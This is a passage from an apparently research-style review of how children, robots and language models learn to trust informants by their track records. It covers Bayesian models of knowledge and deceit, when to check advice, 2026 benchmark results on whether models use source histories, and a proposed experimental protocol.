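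Most cases are less clear. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues separate an informant's general knowledge from knowledge of a particular item. Suppose a generally knowledgeable person knows any given item with probability 0.8, a generally ignorant person knows it with probability 0.2, and anyone who does not know guesses between two answers. Even an agent that was certain which person it was dealing with should expect only 90% accuracy on the next item from the first and 60% from the second. Their model also includes how well informants know what they know, so a mistake offered as a guess counts against an informant less than a confident one. Adults' choices fitted this fuller model best, while four-year-olds' choices fitted a version that used accuracy alone.

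This matters for the 36-point benchmark because Guan's villagers endorse claims outside the topic of their record. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that skill at forecasting extends to the new topic, and that an informant without the skill would be guessing, the ideal contrast is 18 points. A model with a small contrast may be neglecting the record or reasonably doubting that it applies. An experimenter could tell these apart by having the informants also make claims about the river.

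### Informants who lie

A fixed accuracy also leaves out the reason for a mistake. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, propose a model in which the learner works out three unknowns together: the true answer, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is helpful (h). By Bayes' rule:

P(answer, k, h | statement) ∝ P(statement | answer, k, h) × P(answer) × P(k) × P(h)

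Learners can judge an informant by what the informant says about things they already know, such as a ball or a shoe. They can then use that judgment as evidence about answers they don't know. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2017) gives a simple model of how an informant's knowledge and helpfulness determine what they say. It assumes that informants who know the answer always give it if they are helpful and always avoid it if they are not. Informants who don't know the answer are right only by luck, whatever their intentions.

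Suppose each object has four possible names, and the learner starts with even odds on each trait and assumes that both traits stay fixed. After one wrong name, ignorance is the more likely explanation, at 60% to 40% for deceit. After four wrong names in a row, deceit is more likely, at 61%, because an ignorant informant would probably have guessed right at least once. The adults in Ronfard and Lane's game were reasoning along these lines when they decided that the informant was misleading them.

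Stated intent enters this calculation through P(h). In an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, children watched a puppet look under two cups, heard that it was a big liar, and then saw it point to one of the cups. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, but three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet. Shafto and colleagues could reproduce both results with their model by assuming that three-year-olds start with a much stronger belief that people are helpful. They concede that the younger children may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto later fitted the model to studies of people from eight months old to adulthood. They found a clear change with age in reasoning about intent, but no appreciable change in reasoning about knowledge.

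The model of Shafto and colleagues covers informants who always lie, but not those who tell the truth for a while in order to deceive later. Economists have studied the second kind since *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed how people can become credible by giving accurate information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study sources of secret intelligence, note that informants in such models typically build trust before exploiting it. Jøsang and Ismail describe a real attempt on eBay, where three men nearly sold a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

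A longer record does not protect an agent from an adviser who tells the truth on small matters in order to lie on a large one. Suppose one adviser in ten is a liar of this kind and the other nine are always honest. If all of them know the answers, their records are identical until the large matter arrives. After 20 right answers, or 20,000, the agent should still think there is a 10% chance that an adviser will lie on the large matter. Only evidence from comparable stakes, or about the adviser's motives, can lower that figure. Jøsang and Ismail's system offers a partial defence because it can give more weight to reports on expensive transactions.

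Correct advice can also lower trust in an adviser who might be biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses advisers who may share the listener's goals or may always want the same decision, such as a broker with surplus stock to sell. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, the honest kind is right 90% of the time, and the biased kind always says "buy". If the adviser says "buy" and is right, the probability that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 47%, because a biased adviser was certain to say it. If "buy" is wrong, the probability falls to 9%. Morris shows that this can tempt even an honest adviser to give bad advice to avoid looking biased.

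### When to check

Once the agent has estimated p, it has to decide whether to rely on the answer without checking it. Suppose a check lowers the agent's utility by c and always catches an error, and an uncaught error lowers it by L. Relying on the answer without a check has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so the agent should check when this is greater than c.

With c = 1 and L = 20, the agent should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. After n right answers in a row, the Beta-Bernoulli estimate of that chance is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 5% after 18 straight successes, so the agent should stop checking from the nineteenth onwards. If the informant makes one mistake, the estimate doesn't fall to 5% until the record reaches 38 answers. The adviser with 18 right answers out of 20 still has an estimated error rate of 13.6%, so the agent should check that adviser's work unless L is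 less than about 7.3 times c.

An agent with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would never stop checking at these prices, because its estimate of the error rate cannot fall below 1/12, or 8.3%.

This rule treats each decision as if it were the last. If the agent can learn whether an answer was right only by checking it, a check also improves later decisions, so it can be worthwhile even when (1 − p)L is slightly below c. Chu and Huang allow for this in their benchmark, where the agent makes three decisions in a row. For each possible action, they add its immediate expected cost to the expected cost of the best decisions that could follow, and the ideal action is the one with the lowest total. Letting a partner do a job may then be better than using a paid backup, because the agent sees how the partner performs.

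The value of information is how much it improves the expected outcome of the decisions that follow, so information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing. Suppose the agent has to choose between the answers of the two original advisers and could first ask the adviser with 14 right answers out of 20. If this third adviser agrees with the better of the two, the agent becomes more confident in the answer it already preferred. If not, its confidence falls from 86% to 75%, and it still prefers the same answer. Asking would make the agent's belief more accurate on average, but the agent should not give up anything to ask, because its choice would stay the same.

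Information that could change the decision may still cost more than it is worth. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, testing a source costs 0.30 but lowers the expected loss by only 0.046. Language models bought 108 unneeded tests in that part of the benchmark, 61 of which would have been worth nothing even if free.

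## Adapting the child experiments to language models

A robot performed a version of the children's task before agents built on language models existed. In *A Developmental Model of Trust in Humanoid Robots*, Patacchiola (2018) had the humanoid robot iCub repeat Koenig and Harris's object-naming experiment, in which four-year-olds showed a preference for the accurate speaker and three-year-olds did not. In *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind*, Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2022) later reported Thrive, a program for iCub that reproduced two psychological experiments.

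The robot initially knew no objects, so a caregiver taught it the names of six, including a ball and a cup. Two informants then named familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Nobody told the robot which informant was right. When it was confident of an object's name, it checked whether the informant agreed, and the share of agreements became that informant's reputation. A Bayesian network, a set of variables and the probabilities that connect them, combined this reputation with the robot's confidence and the informant's latest suggestion. Its output determined whether the robot learned the suggested name.

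Over 25 runs, the robot scored 0.76 out of 1 for identifying the unreliable informant, against 0.83 for the four-year-olds. It used the reliable informant's label for a new object in an average of 2.0 out of 3 trials, against 2.11 for the children. To imitate three-year-olds, Patacchiola changed the network so that both informants' suggestions carried the same weight. The robot still identified the unreliable informant (0.76, against the children's 0.74), but it used the reliable informant's labels in only 1.4 out of 3 trials (against 1.19). This match is weak evidence about children because Patacchiola built the failure into the network, but it does show that a system can keep an accurate record of informants' reliability without using it to choose between their labels.

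*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that plays a game in which a person points to one of two places where a sticker might be. The robot keeps a separate network for each person. When it meets a stranger, it builds a new network from memories of other people, so a robot that has often been tricked trusts the stranger less at first.

The builders of these robots knew what the machines had learned and from whom. A language model, however, has learned facts, habits and opinions from an enormous amount of text, and any of these could make it appear to trust informants selectively when it does not, or hide selective trust when it does.

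### What can fake or hide selective trust

A model may agree with an informant because it already knows the answer. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the history of their peers (other agents that answer the same questions), partly on mathematics problems. One small model solved 51% of these problems without peers, so some of its agreement with a good peer would come from its own work. Using invented facts avoids this problem, as invented words did in the experiments with children.

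A model's answers may also depend on the informants' names, their positions on the page or which of them spoke last. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving a source's report from second place to first made one model, Qwen3.5-27B, 44 percentage points less likely to support it. Experimenters usually counterbalance the trials, so that each informant has the better record in half of them and speaks first in half, and each answer is listed first in half. A habit such as siding with the last speaker then favours both informants equally. The habit can still hide a real effect of the record, because a model that almost always sides with the last speaker can rarely change its answer in response to anything else. Experimenters should therefore report the effect of order too.

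Prompt length alone can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text about as long as a summary of the evidence, the same model's order effect fell from 42 points to 16. To measure the effect of a track record, an experimenter should compare it with irrelevant text of equal length.

If the informants give reasons, the model may respond to the argument and not to the speaker's record. Zhou and colleagues tested for this with two peers, one right on all five earlier questions and the other wrong on all five. On the new question, the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one right, so a model that relied on the record should have done worse than usual. But when the peers showed their reasoning, the accuracy of the small models Zhou and colleagues had trained on the task changed by at most about 5 points, so these models were apparently relying on the content of the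 answers.

This "flip" test is harder to interpret when the model can solve the problem, because a model that trusts the record but also checks the working would stay accurate too. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested the models with both peers wrong. When the peers gave only answers, accuracy fell to between 5% and 14%, which suggests the models were mostly copying one peer or the other. A cleaner design uses bare claims about invented facts, so the model has no argument to judge and no way to check the claims.

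The child studies are probably also in the model's training data, so the model may recognise two women, a sprinkler attachment and the word "dax" as a test with a known result. The experimenter can move the task to a new setting, generate new words, and include cases that the published studies did not cover, where a model could not just repeat the familiar finding. Pasquini and colleagues suggested one such case, which compares an informant who gave four right answers out of eight with one who gave none out of four.

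Chen's memoryless baseline accounts for models that are cautious with everyone, but a model might still check less than this baseline because it has learned that checks are expensive. Chen replies that such a model would cut its checks on every teammate, whereas the tested models' checking depended on the teammate's record. The notes a model carries between games could also simply contain an instruction to stop checking. Chen answers that writing down a teammate's record and acting on it is what trust means here. That is reasonable if the advice in the notes depends on the teammate, which an experimenter could test by swapping the teammates' names in the notes.

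Finally, a claim can be so implausible that no informant could make a difference. Guan found that models rated some claims about spirits between 0 and 7 out of 100 when nobody endorsed them. After Guan described the village as a place where spirits exist, these ratings rose, and for one model the source contrast on such claims increased from 2 points to 18. If a model rates a claim near 50 before anyone endorses it, the rating has room to rise or fall.

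### The measures and what they leave out

The experimenter can ask the model which informant has the better record and count the correct answers:

identification = ½ × [P(names A | A is better) + P(names B | B is better)]

Averaging the two cases means that a model that always names A scores only 50%. A high score doesn't show that the record influences the model's decisions, and it can overstate what the model knows. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-27B picked the better of two unequal records 99% of the time but never recognised that two records were equal. The test should therefore include some pairs of equal records and offer "they are equal" as an option.

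The source contrast (belief in a claim when the better informant endorses it, minus belief when the weaker one does) measures influence on belief. A contrast of 20 points can arise in different ways. Suppose the model rates a claim at 50% when nobody endorses it. The rating could rise to 70% for the better informant and stay at 50% for the weaker one, or stay at 50% for the better informant and drop to 30% for the weaker one. In the second case the model is only avoiding a bad source, so the experimenter also needs the rating without any endorsement to distinguish the two cases.

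The history-swap effect measures influence on a choice between two conflicting claims:

history-swap effect = P(chooses B's claim | B is better) − P(chooses B's claim | A is better)

Zhang and colleagues gave one source 7 right reports out of 8 and the other 4 out of 8, so their expected accuracies were 0.8 and 0.5. An ideal agent with no other evidence would always choose the more accurate source's claim, giving an effect of 100 points, even if the accuracies were 0.51 and 0.50. The effect therefore shows whether the track record decides the model's choice, but not whether the model's confidence is right.

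For numerical questions, researchers who study advice use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a model guesses that a jar holds 40 marbles, hears 60 from an adviser and changes its answer to 55, it has moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. A high weight may only mean that the model was unsure of its own guess, so the difference in weight between a good adviser and a bad one is more informative. The measure is of little use for invented words, because the model has no first estimate.

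Chen's measure is what the agent spends on checking:

change in checking = checks per game with memory − checks per game without memory

Chen also compares the share of checks a model aims at one teammate when it has memory and when it doesn't. The comparison is needed because the models check the puzzles in a habitual order, starting with the first two, and the teammate whose reliability Chen controls always holds the fourth. Chen leaves out games in which that teammate was wrong, so that the two versions of the model face similar evidence within each game. The measure fails for a model that never checks anyone, which will show no change even though it trusts everybody.

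Regret measures the cost of a decision:

regret = expected loss of the agent's action − expected loss of the best available action

The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss given what the agent could know at the time. Suppose again that a check has a loss of 1 and an uncaught mistake has a loss of 20. Relying on the adviser who was right 18 times out of 20 has an expected loss of 2.7, so failing to check has a regret of 1.7. We can't tell from regret alone why a decision was bad, because an agent can lose the same amount by trusting too much or too little. An agent that always checks will also have no regret whenever checking is best, so the test needs cases where not checking is better.

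### How the agent learns who was right

All these measures work only if the agent could have learned the informants' track records, which depends on the feedback it gets. Guan and Zhang and colleagues print each outcome in the prompt, so the model only has to read it. In Chen's game, the agent has to infer mistakes from conflicts and deaths. A conflict between two informants shows only that at least one is wrong, so the agent needs a third source or a later event to tell which.

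Patacchiola's robot had to judge the answers itself. So do the models in Zhou and colleagues' setup, where the history contains earlier questions and each peer's answers but not the correct ones. An agent's own mistakes make the difference between informants look smaller than it is. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, the agent is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the informants'. It will agree with an informant who is 90% accurate 74% of the time, and with one who guesses 50% of the time, so a 40-point difference in accuracy becomes a 24-point difference in agreement. If the agent is only guessing, it will agree with both equally often, and its failure to prefer the better informant won't show that it can't learn whom to trust.

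The bigger danger is that an informant shares the agent's mistakes. A second copy of the same model may earn an excellent reputation by almost always agreeing with the agent, even if it isn't especially accurate. Patacchiola's robot reduced the problem by updating reputations only when it was confident, but this would not help when it was confident and wrong. If the caregiver had taught it a wrong name, it would have lowered the reputation of any informant who used the right one.

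Feedback can also depend on the agent's own choices. If the agent sees an outcome only after following or checking an informant, an informant it stops consulting cannot improve its record. A basic test should show the model every outcome, whichever informant's answer it chose.

### A protocol

This design combines these controls with the accuracy levels from Pasquini and colleagues' study. The prompt places the model in a museum storeroom where two colleagues, Ilven and Marro, label unfamiliar objects. For each object, the prompt offers two newly invented words, and each colleague picks one without giving a reason. The model then chooses a word, and afterward it is shown the right one from the museum's register, with no mention of either colleague. After eight rounds, one colleague might have been right every time and the other never, or one six times and the other twice.

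The experimenter then saves the conversation and asks each test question in a separate copy of it, with no further feedback. This is an advantage over experiments with children, where one question can act as a reminder for the next. There are eight questions:

- which colleague has the better record, with "equal" and "not enough information" among the options;
- which colleague the model would ask about a new object;
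- which word is right when the colleagues disagree;
- how likely a word is to be right when only the better colleague endorses it, when only the weaker one does, and when nobody does (three questions);
- whether to accept a word from one colleague, choose the other word, or pay one coin to look it up, when a mistake costs five coins (one question for each colleague).

Each set of invented words appears in eight arrangements, which vary who has the better record, who speaks first, and which word comes first. Twenty-five sets give 200 conversations.

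| Condition | Right answers out of eight | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 8 and 0, 8 and 2, 6 and 0, 6 and 2, 6 and 6 | 200 for each pair, 1,000 in all |
| Reversal | 8 and 0, then twelve rounds with the roles exchanged | the same 200 as in the main test, continued |
| Competence cue | 6 and 2, with one colleague introduced as the senior curator | 200 with the title on the better colleague, 200 on the weaker |
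| Stated intent | 6 and 2, with a note that the better colleague earns a bonus if the model is wrong | 200 with the bonus in force from the start, 200 for the test question only |
| Memoryless baseline | no earlier rounds | 200 |

This comes to 2,000 conversations and about 34,000 requests to the model, compared with 24,000 per model in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. With 100 conversations on each side of a swap, the margin of error on a history-swap effect is at most about 14 points, though it may be somewhat larger in practice because conversations that share a set of words are not fully independent. This is precise enough to distinguish the three hypotheses below but not to detect a very small effect. To test memory as well, the experimenter can end the session after the eighth round and let the model keep only its own notes.

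| Test | It tracks records | It follows surface cues | It trusts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-swap effect, unequal records | near 100 points | near 0; the choice depends on order or name | near 0 |
| Source contrast, in the order of the pairs above | 80, 60, 60, 40 and 0 points | near 0 | near 0, with both ratings well above the rating without endorsement |
| Reversal | switches to the other colleague | does not respond | does not respond |
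| Title on the weaker colleague | stays with the better record | sides with the title | no change |
| Bonus from the start | little change | turns against that colleague | no change |
| Bonus on the test question only | may turn against that colleague | turns against that colleague | no change |
| Accept, reject or look up | depends on the record | depends on order or title | accepts every word |

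The source contrasts in the table come from the Beta-Bernoulli estimate, which gives expected accuracies of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% for colleagues with eight, six, two and no right answers. At these prices, the best policy is to accept the word given by a colleague who was right eight times, choose the other word if the colleague was never right, and pay to look it up if the colleague was right six times or twice. Accepting the word given by the colleague who was never right has a regret of four coins.

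The timing of a switch after the reversal also shows how much weight the model gives old evidence. An agent that weights every outcome equally would be indifferent after eight reversed rounds and switch after the ninth. An agent with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would switch after the fifth.

The two bonus conditions differ in whether the better colleague's record already reflects a motive to mislead. In one, the colleague has been earning a bonus for the model's mistakes from the start and was still right six times out of eight, so the motive has evidently done little harm so far. In the other, the bonus applies only to the test question, so the eight earlier rounds provide little evidence of its effect. A model that only counts successes would ignore this new bonus, while one that also reasons about motives should become warier of the colleague.

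The table omits the question about who has the better record because a model could answer it correctly under any of the three hypotheses. The question can still help explain a history-swap effect near zero. If the model also fails to identify the better colleague, it probably never took in the record. If it does identify that colleague, it has the information but is not using it, like Patacchiola's altered robot.

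## Experiments that show the model a written record

A model that is shown a written record doesn't have to notice or remember how each source performed, but it can still misread the record, or read it correctly and decide on other grounds. Experiments from 2026 found that several models could identify the source with the better record with almost perfect accuracy but barely used the record in their decisions.

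### Knowing the better source without following it

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional cases in which sources disagree about an everyday fact, such as where something is stored, who has a particular job, or which version of a document is current. The cases take forms such as email threads, group chats, meeting minutes and incident reports.

In one case, a trusted record places a reference binder in one of two cabinets, the upper or the lower, at 10:00. Two sources then disagree about which cabinet it is in. The prompt also describes eight earlier cases in which someone checked both sources' reports. One source was right in seven and the other in four. The new evidence is deliberately imperfect. For instance, a photograph might show only the first part of the binder's identifying tag. The model must say which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00, replying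 only with the letter of its answer.

Zhang and colleagues then swap the two histories and ask again in a fresh conversation. For the 300 most tightly controlled cases, the table shows how much the swap changes the model's choices (the history-swap effect) and how often the model can name the better source. The table omits four small models that gave many unusable replies or misidentified the better source more than a fifth of the time.

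| Model | Identifies the better source | History-swap effect (points) | Effect of event time (points) | Effect of page order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 25 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 68 | −14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 4 | 70 | −28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 52 | −44 |
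| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 0 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 44 | −8 |

GPT-6 Sol sided with the source that had the better history every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified that source just as well, but its choice never changed. Misreading the record cannot explain the small effects, because the effect was still under 1 point when Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap.

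The last two columns show how the models respond to rival cues. Event time is how much more often a model accepts a report about 12:00, which is later than the time in the trusted record, than one about 08:00, which is earlier. A sensible agent should take event time into account, since an 08:00 report is out of date. Page order, which a sensible agent should ignore, is the change in how often a model accepts the report when it moves ahead of the trusted record in the text. A negative number means that the model favours whichever comes last.

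A model can weigh evidence carefully and still neglect past accuracy, as GPT-5.4 did in another set of prompts. In these, two speakers passed on either the same original observation or two separate ones. That difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, while swapping the track records changed them by only 6.

Zhang and colleagues do not treat any answer to the binder question as correct, and an effect of zero is not necessarily a mistake. The 10:00 record agrees with one of the two reports. Suppose the better source (expected accuracy 80%) says that the binder has moved since 10:00 and the weaker one (50%) says that it hasn't. The better source's report multiplies the odds of a move by four, so an agent should believe it only if it already thought a move was more than 20% likely. An agent that thinks binders rarely move should give the same answer whichever source has the better history.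 The half-visible tag is also a reason to stick with the 10:00 record.

This defence does not fit Qwen3.5-27B well. It accepted a 12:00 report over the 10:00 record more than half the time, so it did not seem to treat moves as rare. Page order also strongly affected its choices. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave both sources good histories or both sources poor ones. This changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by less than 1 point and GPT-6 Sol's by 94 points.

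### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get three Qwen models to use the histories. They inserted extra text just before the question and measured the history-swap effect again, this time on all 500 cases.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
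| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The restated facts were already in the prompt, so the two larger models had this information but were not using it before the restatement. Arranging the facts as a ledger made little further difference.

The rule had the largest effect. It is the same for every case and tells the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether the reports are independent, and when the events happened. This result is harder to interpret, because a model told to consider past reliability may only be following that instruction. It does show that the larger models can combine a source's history with the other evidence, even when they can reply only with a letter, although they mostly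 don't do this without the rule.

Nothing made Qwen3.5-9B use the histories, although it could usually identify the better source. Adding the rule did, however, increase its sensitivity to whether two reports came from separate observations, from 36 to 58 points.

In an earlier, simpler test, Zhang and colleagues added only the number of times each source had been right. The history-swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and stayed at zero for Qwen3.8-27B. They did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B, so it is unclear whether anything would have changed that model's choices.

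A similar gap appears when a source's reputation comes from the model's training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what figure a real news site had given, and asked again. Each of the 132 sites had a published reliability score. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

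Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again, to test whether the models misjudged the sites or failed to act on their judgments. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The size of the models' revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the published scores. The models therefore seem to do both. However, even an ideal agent's revisions would not correlate perfectly with reliability, because how far it should revise an answer also depends on how far that answer was from the site's figure.

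### How far a forecaster's record carries

In Guan's river village, models used the record much more. All six recalled the better forecaster's score fairly well, estimating 14 to 18 correct weeks when the true number was 18. When asked which forecaster they would consult, they picked the better one at least 96% of the time.

The table shows the source contrast, which is the rating out of 100 with the better forecaster's endorsement minus the rating with the weaker forecaster's. In the last two columns, the better forecaster also explains how he makes his forecasts.

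| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, forecaster reads a marked post | Natural causes, forecaster credits a river spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
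| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 11.5 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −13.1 |

For new forecasts, an ideal agent would show a contrast of 36 points if the claim starts out at 50%, and the contrast can reach 43 points if it starts at about 28%. Qwen's 41 points and Sonnet's 38 are therefore reasonable. An ideal agent would show Llama's 15.5 points if its prior expectations about forecasters carried as much weight as 32 observations, which would be cautious but not absurd.

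The claims about natural causes concern other events in the village. For example, one forecaster might say that a blight reached the orchard on seed from the market town, or that the mill wall cracked because the ground was settling. Five of the models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credit on such claims. An ideal agent would do this if it thought there was a 50% to 83% chance that skill at forecasting the river extended to orchards and walls. That range seems high, although someone who watches the river closely may well be observant about other things.

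Llama hardly used the forecasting record to judge other kinds of claims. Its contrast was 3 points for natural causes and −1 for other claims about the river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the village built its bridge. The other five models had contrasts of 13 to 25 points on those river claims. Setting the record aside makes sense for claims about the orchard, but less sense for claims about the river.

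### Spirits

No model gave the better forecaster much extra credit for spiritual explanations, such as that a spirit had cracked the mill wall. When nobody endorsed these explanations, Qwen and Llama gave them average ratings of 0.0 and 0.3, so the explanations were probably too implausible to these two models for any endorsement to help. The other four models gave average ratings between 4 and 7. If those four had fully applied the forecaster's record to claims about spirits, his endorsement should have raised their ratings by 16 to 25 points. The actual contrasts were 0 to 6 points, so these models seem to have treated the record as largely irrelevant.

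Guan tested this by telling the models that they had always lived in the village and that everyone there knew that the river, the mill and the orchard had spirits. Ratings of unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. Qwen now gave the better forecaster 18 points more credit on spiritual claims, slightly more than on natural ones. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 points more credit on spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 on natural ones. DeepSeek also favored the better forecaster more on natural claims than on spiritual ones, but by a smaller margin. Llama's difference in credit stayed near zero on both.

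These results fit the idea that Qwen's ratings had been too low to move, whereas the other models had treated the record's relevance as doubtful. But the test changes both the facts of the village and the role the model plays, so a model may have been imitating what a believer would say.

The models' trust also depended on how the forecaster explained his method, even though the log was the same. Every model gave him 5 to 18 points less credit on natural causes when he said his forecasts came from a river spirit than when he said he read a marked post. When he cited the spirit, GPT-5 and Llama even rated natural explanations lower if he endorsed them than if the forecaster with the chance-level record did. Citing the spirit gained him almost no extra credit on spiritual claims.

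It is reasonable to consider a forecaster's method when judging how far his record applies to other questions. Someone who measures the water may be good at finding natural causes in general, whereas someone who reports what a spirit showed him may be right for reasons he doesn't understand. Part of the penalty is probably for using a method nobody can check. When the forecaster credited an "intuitive sense" of the river, Haiku and Qwen marked him down at least as much as when he credited a spirit. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek marked him down less for intuition than for the spirit, so mentioning a spirit seems in itself to have reduced his credibility with them.

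Sonnet was the only model that clearly extended the forecaster's record to claims about spirits because he credited a spirit for his forecasts, and it did so only when the prompt said that spirits existed. Its contrast on spiritual claims was then 14 points, compared with 3 when he based his forecasts on a marked post. Even when the prompt didn't describe a village inhabited by spirits, DeepSeek gave the better river forecaster 31.5 points more credit on real religious claims, such as that God answers prayer. That figure comes from six claims, with one response to each prompt, so it may not be typical.

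The rest of the experiment is also small, with only eight pairs of natural and spiritual explanations, so differences of a few points between models may well be noise. The gap between natural and spiritual causes is more reliable, since it appeared in all eight pairs for Haiku, Sonnet and DeepSeek.

### When the reliable peer is wrong

In the flip test by Zhou and colleagues, the peer with a perfect record is wrong and the peer that had always been wrong is right. The table compares the flip test with the other versions of the test for two small models, which Zhou and colleagues had trained by rewarding correct final answers. The peers gave answers without reasoning. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of the same models trained to work alone.

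| Model and task | Working alone | Only the reliable peer is right | Only the unreliable peer is right | Both peers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 65% | 73% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 38% | 43% | 51% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, coding | 64% | 76% | 68% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, coding | 43% | 60% | 51% | 5% |

If the models had followed the reliable peer, their accuracy when only the unreliable peer was right should have fallen almost as low as when both were wrong. It fell by 8 to 11 points in three cases and rose by 8 in the fourth. These changes are also imprecise. Every mathematics score is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests that the test had only 37 questions, so an 11-point drop would be four questions.

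Qwen solved about two thirds of the mathematics problems alone, but only 5% when both peers gave wrong answers. These models relied heavily on their peers but paid little attention to which peer had been right before.

However, the histories contain no verified answers, so the models may not have known which peer had been right. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether these two models could work it out. The two models may therefore have failed because they could not identify the better peer, whereas the larger Qwen models in the binder experiment failed even though they identified the better source almost perfectly.

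In a later experiment with four peers, five other models identified the reliable peer 82% to 100% of the time on questions from a broad knowledge test. On graduate-level science questions, the three larger models did so 85% to 93% of the time, but the two smaller ones did so only 40% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Without verified answers, models are worse at recognising a reliable peer on subjects they know less well, where they need its advice more.

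In this later test, the models first wrote a summary of each peer's reliability and then answered the new question with only the summary available. Some now relied heavily on the record. When the historically reliable peer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 97% to 47%, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 92% to 52%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 86% to 81%.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the same test for these models with the raw history, so the models might have relied on the record even without the summary. The summary resembles the restated facts that helped the larger Qwen models, so it may have helped here too.

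It is also unclear whether Gemini trusted the reliable peer too much. Under the Beta-Bernoulli formula, a peer with five right answers out of five has an expected accuracy of 86%, the same as Gemini's score when working alone. An ideal agent would follow the peer when unsure and keep its own answer when confident. GPT-5-mini's results look more like this, since it scored about as well with a misleading peer as alone.

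### Why one model gives opposite results

Qwen3.5-27B appears in two of these studies, with apparently opposite results. In the binder experiment, the record changed its choices by less than 1 point. In the river village experiment, its contrast on new forecasts was 41 points, the largest of any model. The strength of the records can't explain this difference, because the two sources in the binder experiment differ by 30 points in expected accuracy and the two forecasters in the river village differ by 36.

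The form of the answer may explain some of the difference. Guan asked for a rating, which can reflect a small change in the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues asked for a choice, and had Qwen always give its most probable answer. If exchanging the histories lowered the probability Qwen assigned to one cabinet from 90% to 70%, its answer would stay the same. Sampling a model's answer to the same question many times can reveal such changes.

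*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested small models this way, asking each multiple-choice question up to 500 times. In one test, the prompt suggested an answer and stated how often its source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and a suggestion from one that is never right should make the model less likely to choose that answer. Yet two models, including a much smaller Qwen, chose the suggested answer more often in both cases, even though they reasoned before answering. Asking each question only once would have missed much of this effect.

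But a forced choice can also exaggerate a small effect. If the other evidence were evenly balanced, even a slight preference for the better source would decide every answer. The format can therefore hide the record's influence only if something else already determines the answer.

Several things could affect the model's answer in the binder case. The trusted record supports one side, the tag is only partly visible, and Qwen3.5-27B is strongly affected by the order of the text. In the river village, one forecaster makes one claim, nobody contradicts him, and the log is the only obvious evidence about whether to believe him.

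The form of the record also matters. Guan's log is a table with each forecast beside its outcome, whereas the binder case describes the sources' histories within a longer story. Adding the sources' scores raised Qwen's history-swap effect to about 22 points, so the original presentation seems to have made the record easy to overlook. Even with the scores, most of Qwen's choices did not change when the histories were swapped.

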